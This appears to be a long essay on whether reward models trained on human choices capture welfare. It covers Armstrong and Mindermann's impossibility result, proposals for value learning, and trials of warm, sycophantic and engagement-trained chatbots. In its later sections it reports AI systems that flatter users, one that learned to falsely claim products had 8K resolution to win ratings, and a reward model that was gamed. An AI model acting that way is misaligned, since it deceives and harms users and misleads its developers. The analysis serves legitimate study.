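Stories reflect what writers believe about welfare, so the final stage would need real people. Several hundred smokers could keep diaries for a year and share their medical and financial records with researchers. At random moments, they would report how much they were enjoying a cigarette and how strongly they craved one. Some would take a drug that reduced craving. The researchers would give the model only the diaries and purchases, then compare its internal scores with the other measurements. If two smokers each bought a pack a day but only one enjoyed it, a representation of welfare should usually distinguish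 them. If the scores followed the number of packs instead, they would represent how strongly the smokers were drawn to cigarettes, not their welfare.

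## Why choices alone do not reveal what is good for the chooser

Developers commonly train reward models on people's choices because choices cost less to collect than diaries, medical records or drug trials. A reward model gives higher scores to the things people pick, but a high score alone does not show that something is good for them.

### From choices to scores

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how developers build a typical reward model. They take a language model, add a small final layer that turns its internal activity into a single score, and adjust the model until its scores predict which of two answers people pick. They usually connect scores to picks with the Bradley-Terry model:

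P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of two options, and P is the probability that a person picks i. If the scores are equal, P is 50 percent. During training, each pick adds a penalty equal to the negative log of the probability the model had given to the option the person picked.

The same formula can describe choices that don't involve chatbots. Suppose a woman has a free half hour every evening, and on 88 percent of evenings she scrolls on her phone instead of going for a walk. The table shows how well different score gaps fit her choices.

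| Score for scrolling minus score for walking | Predicted share of evenings spent scrolling | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.433 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.367 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.409 |

Training would therefore settle on a gap of about 2. Only the gap affects the predictions, so scores of 102 and 100 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 0. The scores can't show whether either activity does her any good, and she may find both half hours dreary. The gap also isn't a reliable measure of how much the choice matters to her. Almost everyone would take $11 over $10 every time, which would produce a very large gap between options that differ by only a dollar.

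If a reward model scores scrolling 2 units above walking, the woman it describes might enjoy scrolling 2 units more. She might also enjoy it 1 unit less, if notifications and the sight of the phone add a pull of 3 toward scrolling (−1 + 3 = 2). Like Ruth and Vera with their phone game, these two women behave identically, so the reward model would give both the same scores, but a hedonist would tell the first to carry on and the second to go for a walk.

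More choices could show which woman enjoys scrolling, but only if notifications add to the pull of scrolling and not to the enjoyment. If both women kept their phones in a drawer, the one who enjoys scrolling would still choose it 88 percent of the time, while the other would choose it only 27 percent of the time. But notifications may also make scrolling more fun, because they mean that a friend has written. A woman who scrolled less without them might then be missing something she enjoyed.

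### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Inferring what an agent values from its behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Lambert describes reward modeling as closely related to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty with the two women is completely general. They divided a person into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into action and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, meaning everything she would do in every situation:

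p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's policy π can't work out her reward function R without further assumptions. For any reward function, however absurd, we can define a planner that ignores it and always produces π. That planner and reward function together fit her behavior perfectly, so her behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the smoker does, including what she says. Her complaints about her craving count as evidence about her values only if the observer assumes that she is sincere and understands herself.

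The mistake could be serious. An AI's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever an AI does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under at least one reward function it can't rule out.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both. Any pair that fits the person has to reproduce her behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that generates the behavior alone. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

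- She values nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
- She values doing whatever she in fact does at each moment, and she always chooses perfectly.
- She hates doing whatever she in fact does, and she always chooses the worst option.

In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be ones like "people are fully rational". By that explanation, the smoker was doing exactly what she wanted at the time whenever she tried to quit and whenever she smoked again.

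Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account of a person from its opposite. Suppose a woman values her health and is fairly good at looking after it. Her behavior fits equally well with wanting to be ill and being fairly bad at making herself ill. The two descriptions are about equally simple, since a programmer could turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

The last step of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include facts about human error that behavior alone doesn't settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. A good objection is that if people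 really do have desires and plan around them, the shortest program for their behavior might work by representing those desires. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since each is a description of the behavior with something added.

The objection has a parallel in physics, where simplicity seems to help physicists find laws even though someone could describe the universe as a complete list of events with no laws. But an astronomer can predict an eclipse without deciding exactly where the laws end and the starting conditions begin. An AI that helps the smoker has to decide which of her tendencies express her values and which are mistakes, because it should serve her values and correct her mistakes. Even if the objection is right, the mirror image would still be only a few symbols longer than the truth, which is a small difference to rely on when deciding whether to make someone healthy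 or ill.

### Assumptions about human error

The usual reply is that observers can rule out some explanations of a person's choices by assuming something about how people make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are less common than minor ones. It works poorly when mistakes are systematic. If a smoker resolves not to smoke but does so every evening, the model will count her repeated mistake as a strong preference for smoking.

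Programmers could instead give the model a list of known biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, but they might leave out an important one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and thought. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An AI built on this assumption would give more weight to decisions people made after thinking for longer, so it would give the smoker's resolution to quit more weight than a cigarette she lit absentmindedly.

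Resource rationality seems less useful for explaining cravings. The smoker who drives to a shop at night has thought carefully about how to get cigarettes. If Robinson and Berridge are right, her problem is an exaggerated attraction to smoking rather than a lack of time to think.

Some assumptions about error are factual claims that scientists can test by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and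 whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

Neuroscientists do something similar when they look for separate systems behind "wanting" and "liking". But the parts of the brain aren't labeled like the parts of Alice's program, so neuroscientists have to work out what each one represents. If they succeeded, they could discover that notifications make people want to use their phones more without making them enjoy it more.

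Suppose a woman is drawn to scrolling but enjoys it less than other things she could do. An observer who knew this still could not discover that enjoyment is what matters, because a desire theorist could hold that she benefits from getting what she is drawn to. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer needs to infer people's goals from their choices "normative", because these assumptions include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

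People don't share all the assumptions they use to interpret behavior. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that took its assumptions from human judgment would have to take them from particular people at a particular time.

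### Liking, wanting and approving

If choices mix several things together, an AI could try to measure each separately. A 2018 proposal distinguishes liking, wanting and approving. The AI would estimate liking from people's faces, body language and answers to questionnaires, wanting from their choices, and approving from what they say they prefer. The three occur in every combination. Many people like and approve of a hobby but can rarely bring themselves to start, while someone with an addiction may want a drug that she neither likes nor approves of.

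This would tell the two women apart, since one would look happier than the other while scrolling. But choices are an imperfect measure of what people want. When a man refuses cake because he is on a diet, his choice reflects what he approves of more than what he wants.

The AI would also have to combine the measures. The invented scores below describe three ways the dieter's afternoon could go.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
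| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He sees the cake and eats it | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| He sees the cake and resists | 0 | −4 | 3 |
| He never sees the cake | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the AI adds the columns, the best outcome is that he eats the cake, with a total of 3. If it counts approval twice, the best outcome is that he never sees the cake, with 4. If it ignores wanting, the best outcome is that he sees the cake and resists, with 3. Under the 2018 proposal, the method of combining the columns would be chosen case by case. That is reasonable for a household assistant deciding where to put a cake, but it means the measurements don't determine what is best for him.

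### Values as concepts with feelings attached

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes studying the feelings that help produce choices. In one test it describes, children point at a tray of two treats or a tray of five, knowing that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. A model that inferred preferences from choices alone would wrongly conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

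Sotala suggests that a person's values are concepts she has come to associate with reward, and that her brain records the association partly as affect, a positive or negative feeling attached to the concept. An AI would find out what she finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use the map to predict how she would value new situations. To stop the AI from rewriting her brain to make her easier to please, Sotala proposes that it check whether she would approve of its actions, given her present values.

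He gives "liking" priority over "wanting" because values that involve "liking" seem closer to what people truly care about, while "wanting" alone resembles a compulsion. He admits that this is an intuition that needs further investigation. The intuition is reasonable, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and the brain evidence can't supply it.

Feelings can also attach to the wrong things. Sotala mentions that someone afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any situation where a friend might invite her there. He uses the example to show that feelings spread as a theory of learning would predict. But an AI that followed the map would help her avoid more and more of her friends, when she might be much better off losing the fear. Checking with her present values would help only if she already disapproved of the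 fear. Sotala also concedes that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, which is mainly what it would have to explain about the smoker.

### The brain's own reward function

Feelings about particular concepts depend on a person's history. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, considered whether an AI should aim at something more basic, the reward function a person is born with. This is the person's innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. People are probably born disposed to treat food, sex and some kinds of social contact as good, and injury and illness as bad, but they have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

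Butlin tests any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. To apply the test without settling on a theory of welfare, he uses a list of goods that objective list theorists commonly accept. He is also wary of any target that would give a high score to life on the experience machine.

The reward function matches the list fairly well. If people get high social reward only from real friends and family, a high-reward life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It may also contain knowledge and achievement. People explore and play without any other reward, and some researchers explain this by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-reward life would include learning and developing one's abilities. The reward function is also arguably fundamental, since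 people acquire their other values by learning from it and would have acquired different ones in other circumstances.

Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism, one of which is that the brain has to produce its own reward signals. A textbook learning program receives its reward from outside, as a player receives points in a game. A person receives only sights, tastes and other sensations, and her brain works out how rewarding they are. If the part of her that learns is a small agent inside her head, and reward is the signal it receives, then an electrode that produced the signal directly would give her a high-reward life.

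Nothing in the brain's machinery determines whether the reward function is about food and friends or about signals, so we can't determine from that machinery whether the electrode satisfies the function or only triggers it falsely. Addictive drugs raise this problem in practice, because they act on the reward system without providing any of the things it evolved to detect.

Butlin also worries that nobody knows how pleasure is related to reward. A pleasant life on the experience machine would score very highly if pleasure is the reward, but it might not if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among others.

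The most serious worry is that people may not have a single reward function. Many researchers think the brain learns values through several systems, which could have different reward functions. An AI could try to serve all of them, but it would then have to weigh them against one another, as with liking, wanting and approving. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case there would be no reward function to find.

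### Looking beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the right kind of preference. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't basic enough to be the target. A man's preference for one film over another doesn't show whether he cares about the acting or wants to please his daughter, so a model based only on that preference will generalize badly to other films. People may also have no preference between some options. Someone choosing between a democracy where she would risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equally good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

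Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also observe that the people who supply data for reward models are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not reporting what they want for themselves. Developers therefore already train AI systems to meet standards for a role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making this the explicit aim. A general-purpose system would have to meet the standard of a good assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate what that involves. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone values, put her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and leave hard choices to her.

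Such an assistant wouldn't need a theory of welfare to help the woman with her evenings. It could ask whether she is happy with how she spends them, and offer to silence her notifications if she isn't. A harder case is that of women whose communities have taught them to eat last. They may say that they are content, and a good assistant would have to decide whether to raise the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that nobody has a settled way to tell acceptable changes of values from unacceptable ones. Li reports a related proposal to use only values that come with a justification, so that norms that arose from addiction or manipulation aren't mistaken for values, but someone would still have to judge the justifications.

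De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, keeps the aim of learning what a person values, but would have the AI learn why she values it. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the man react to one. He infers it from other things the man presumably values, such as his health. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

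V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the person thinks o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much she expects it to improve or worsen her prospects for some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose that Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even if it is worth nothing in itself. A model that saw her get the shot and concluded that she enjoys being vaccinated would miss the reason. It would not predict that she also avoids a coughing colleague.

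This improves predictions of what people would want in new situations, and it reveals some of their mistakes. If a man smokes because he thinks it is harmless, the AI can calculate what a cigarette would be worth to him if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the AI should then go by what the man wants now or by what he would want if he knew. The smoker who knows the risks is a harder case, because her craving doesn't depend on a false belief or serve any further goal. The formula has no separate term for cravings, so an AI would probably include hers in r, as something she values for its own sake. The AI also has to learn r, and if it has only behavior to learn from, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again.

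### What each proposal needs to be real

None of these proposals strictly requires welfare to be a natural kind. Most depend on something else in people being real, and all of them require someone to make a decision about value.

| Target | What has to be real | What someone still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking, wanting and approving | Three states that can be measured separately | How much weight each one gets |
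| Affect | A positive or negative quality that many concepts share | When a feeling should give way to a considered judgment |
| The brain's reward function | One innate function, or a few that can be combined | Whether a high-reward life is a good one |
| Standards for a role | Enough agreement to set the standards | Whose agreement counts, and what harms people |
| Values inferred from other values | Basic values and beliefs that explain the rest | Whether to correct for false beliefs |

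If valence is a natural kind, as Carruthers believes, an AI could compare very different experiences on one scale, which would strengthen the case for targeting affect. Standards for a role depend least on facts about the brain. They also suit pluralists about welfare, who would expect an AI that assists a nurse to need different standards from one that assists an urban planner.

If welfare were a natural kind, developers could study it more directly. They could start with lives that the theories of welfare agree about, find what the good ones have in common, and use that to judge less obvious cases. If the good lives shared a network of the kind Bishop describes, developers would have less need to set weights by hand, because they could study how much each good helps sustain the others. But they would need to observe whole lives over many years, and they would learn very little about a woman's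 life from a record of how often she picks her phone over a walk.

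## What happens when AI is shaped by what people choose

Developers who train a chatbot on people's choices should produce one that people like to choose, but it may or may not do them good. Since 2025, researchers have begun to test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently and following them for weeks.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly one language model, Llama 3.1, sought a relationship with its users. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, describes feelings and experiences as if it had them, and acts as though it wants to become closer. The researchers trained a direction in the model's internal activity, similar to the emotion vectors in Claude, that produces this behavior. They added or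 subtracted it to create five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the ordinary model at 0. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as a setting of about 0.3.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the rest debated British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, then answered more questions roughly a month later. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

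| What people reported | Average difference, warmer minus colder | Change over the four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |

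The gap in engagement narrowed as people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. Overall, people found the +0.5 setting most appealing and liked the warmest version less. By the end, those who had used the warmer versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in the future.

The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05), so a large benefit is very unlikely. Social health didn't differ significantly either. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warmer version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

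Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warm chatbots are most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. In their data, the preference for warmer versions shrank over a month, but people still found those versions more engaging. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the remaining lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but we can't tell from the trial whether that would have happened. A developer who used first-day ratings would have favored the same versions as one who waited four weeks, but might have given up too much accuracy for warmth.

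### Dependence or friendship

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as "liking" and "wanting" diverging, as in theories of addiction. But they used questionnaires, which don't directly measure the neural processes that Berridge describes. They measured "liking" by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and "wanting" by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." A reader can be sad to finish a novel without feeling any urge to reread it, and her sadness is partly evidence that she enjoyed it.

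The trial also fixed how often people used the chatbot, so they had little chance to show "wanting" by what they did. At the end, though, they could spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent did, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single conversation. But the warmer versions as a group didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, and none of these results is evidence of sensitization.

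The researchers also classified individuals by whether their liking and their sadness about the conversations ending rose or fell, counting a slight change the same as a steep one. For 23 percent of people, sadness rose while liking fell, and for 45 percent, both rose. Giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one would be expected to put one more person in the first group.

In a healthy friendship, too, attachment grows and novelty fades. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a healthy relationship brings benefits as attachment deepens. In their trial, people felt less understood over the weeks and had no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health.

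This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Participants came to feel less understood whichever version of the chatbot they used, including the cold ones, and half of them were debating policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Ten minutes a day with a new human acquaintance might not have changed anyone's loneliness score in a month either, but the trial had no such comparison group. The trial does show that people can miss a chatbot more without measurably benefiting more from it, which weakens the case for treating attachment as a sign of benefit.

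### Flattery and heavy use

In the same model, the settings that increased warmth also made it more likely to agree with users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement more directly, in five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest experiment, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to discuss personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas that involved questionable behavior, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because uncritical agreement could do harm in such cases.

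People with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one, rating them 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people compared their friends and family with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as they did. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being, so a hedonist may see little harm in it. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself has more reason to worry, especially if people who are less satisfied with their friends eventually see less of them, which a three-week study is too short to show.

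In one result that conflicts with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, and to a lesser extent by the neutral one. A growing sense of being understood therefore can't be what distinguishes friendship from attachment to a chatbot. People who used the flattering chatbot also felt no better understood by other people.

In another of the five experiments, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Reward models learn from similar comparisons, and someone comparing chatbots after a few minutes can't take into account how she will feel about her friends in three weeks.

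*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. Researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. An early version reported that voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

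In the early analysis, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because people having a bad month for other reasons might have talked to it more. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't separate its effects from those of holidays or the season. Averages may also hide harm to a few people. OpenAI found that emotional conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group, even among heavy users of its voice feature.

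### Paying people to stay off social media

Economists have run better tests of habits people choose, because they can pay some people to stop. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. They knew less about the news than users who stayed on Facebook, but reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations). Yet before the experiment, the typical user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks.

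People's reports suggest that they were slightly better off without Facebook, even though the amount of money they would accept to leave it suggests that it benefits them a great deal. This may be partly because they misjudged what leaving would be like, since those who had left used Facebook less after the experiment ended. But a desire theorist could reply that people use Facebook to keep up with news and friends, and that a mood questionnaire doesn't measure whether they succeed. The gain was also small. It was smaller still in experiments with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election, where leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

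*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested whether people use their phones more than they want to. When the researchers paid people to cut down on social media, use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is partly a habit. Other participants received a tool for limiting their future screen time and cut their use by about 16 percent without being paid to. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This estimate requires treating the plans people make in advance as a better guide to their interests than what they do at the time. That assumption is plausible but normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

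People may also use a product mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. But on average, the same students would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. A reward model trained on their use of the app would learn that they value TikTok, even though many of them would prefer that nobody at their college had it.

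### What developers train on

Developers of social chatbots have openly trained them on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model trained on whether users kept talking and whether they asked the chatbot to try again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) details a more elaborate method that Meta has since used for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

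Meta's main training signal came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used these predictions to select training examples. It relied more on the annotators because the data on users' behavior were noisy. The team then compared each new version with the previous one in seven-day tests on real users. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in how often people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them.

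The eighth version shows how a reward model can mislead its developers. The reward model scored its replies above the old version's on 70.7 percent of user prompts, yet use fell by 2.9 percent. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that scored well rather than ones that pleased users. Nie and colleagues now treat any figure above 65 percent as a warning. This helps them catch cases where the scores no longer track engagement, but engagement may itself be a poor guide to what benefits people. Seven days is also a short test, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues the warmer versions would still have had most of their initial advantage after a week.

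Some developers choose short-term signals that predict long-term use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "love" reactions, partly because these reactions correlate with long-term retention. It warns that the model would mostly reward a positive tone if used alone. *GenRec* (2026) describes a similar approach to recommendations at Netflix. Long-term measures are noisy and delayed, so the company gives more weight in training to the kinds of viewing that past data link to good long-term outcomes.

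OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave users' immediate reactions more influence. Its training signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules and liked by users. In April 2025, an update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It thinks that several changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) includes its admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

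That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent for someone who wants help with a tax form. But people may return because a product is useful or because it is compelling, and counting visits doesn't show which. Ruth and Vera, for example, would open their game equally often, although Ruth enjoys it twice as much. OpenAI said it was also improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

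Anthropic relies partly on written standards. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior the company wants from its model and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. The model critiques and revises its own answers according to these principles, so training doesn't depend solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to train AI to meet the standards of a role. Using written standards makes the system less dependent on what users like, but the company must decide what is good for them and still needs evidence about whether the standards work.

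### Ratings that wait for the outcome

If immediate ratings are the problem, developers could ask people later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea with simulated customers. In one setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see their full details. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

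- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys one that has it

A shopper who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

When the simulated shoppers rated the chatbot immediately after talking to it, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their true score below zero. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. When the shoppers rated it only after learning what they had bought, training raised both satisfaction and the true score. False claims could no longer raise its ratings, because the shoppers discovered the truth first. Liang and colleagues confirmed the second method's advantage in a study with real people.

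A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband may not know for years whether she chose well, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out. If she rates her choice later, she may favor whatever she has grown used to. Waiting to rate the choice corrects mistakes about what will happen, but she still needs some standard for judging the result.

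*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should target long-term well-being, which existing approaches don't do. It proposes that every major provider offer an optional mode with this aim. The provider would contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation to ask about regret or progress toward their goals, using established questionnaires about flourishing and life satisfaction as well. At first, the answers would only help evaluate the chatbot. Once researchers had validated them, developers could also use them for training, for example by having a model predict from the start of a conversation how things would turn out.

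Any one conversation has little effect on a person's life, so its effect on well-being is hard to measure. Suppose two chatbots differed in their effect on well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, roughly the size of the gains from leaving Facebook or Instagram. Detecting this four times out of five would take about 6,300 people on each chatbot, though fewer if researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. A company with millions of users could run that test on two finished models but not on every reply, so developers fall back on signals such as thumbs-up buttons. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge concerns about privacy and about companies imposing their own idea of a good life, so they would make the mode optional and let users overrule its advice.

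Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, because most of their participants chose flattery even after trying the alternatives. The screen-time experiment gives some reason for optimism, since people limited their own future use when they had a way to. Similarly, someone may choose a frank adviser on Sunday for the week ahead, even if she would pick a flattering one in the middle of an argument with her sister. Developers could test this by asking people to choose a style a week in advance and comparing those choices with the ones they make during a conversation.

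Training a chatbot on well-being scores would also give it a new way to go wrong. It could raise a user's score by helping her repair a friendship, or by persuading her that she never needed the friend. If she believed it, she might report the same satisfaction either way, and training based only on how she said she felt would reward both equally. To tell them apart, the developers would have to find out whether she still had the friend and decide whether that mattered.
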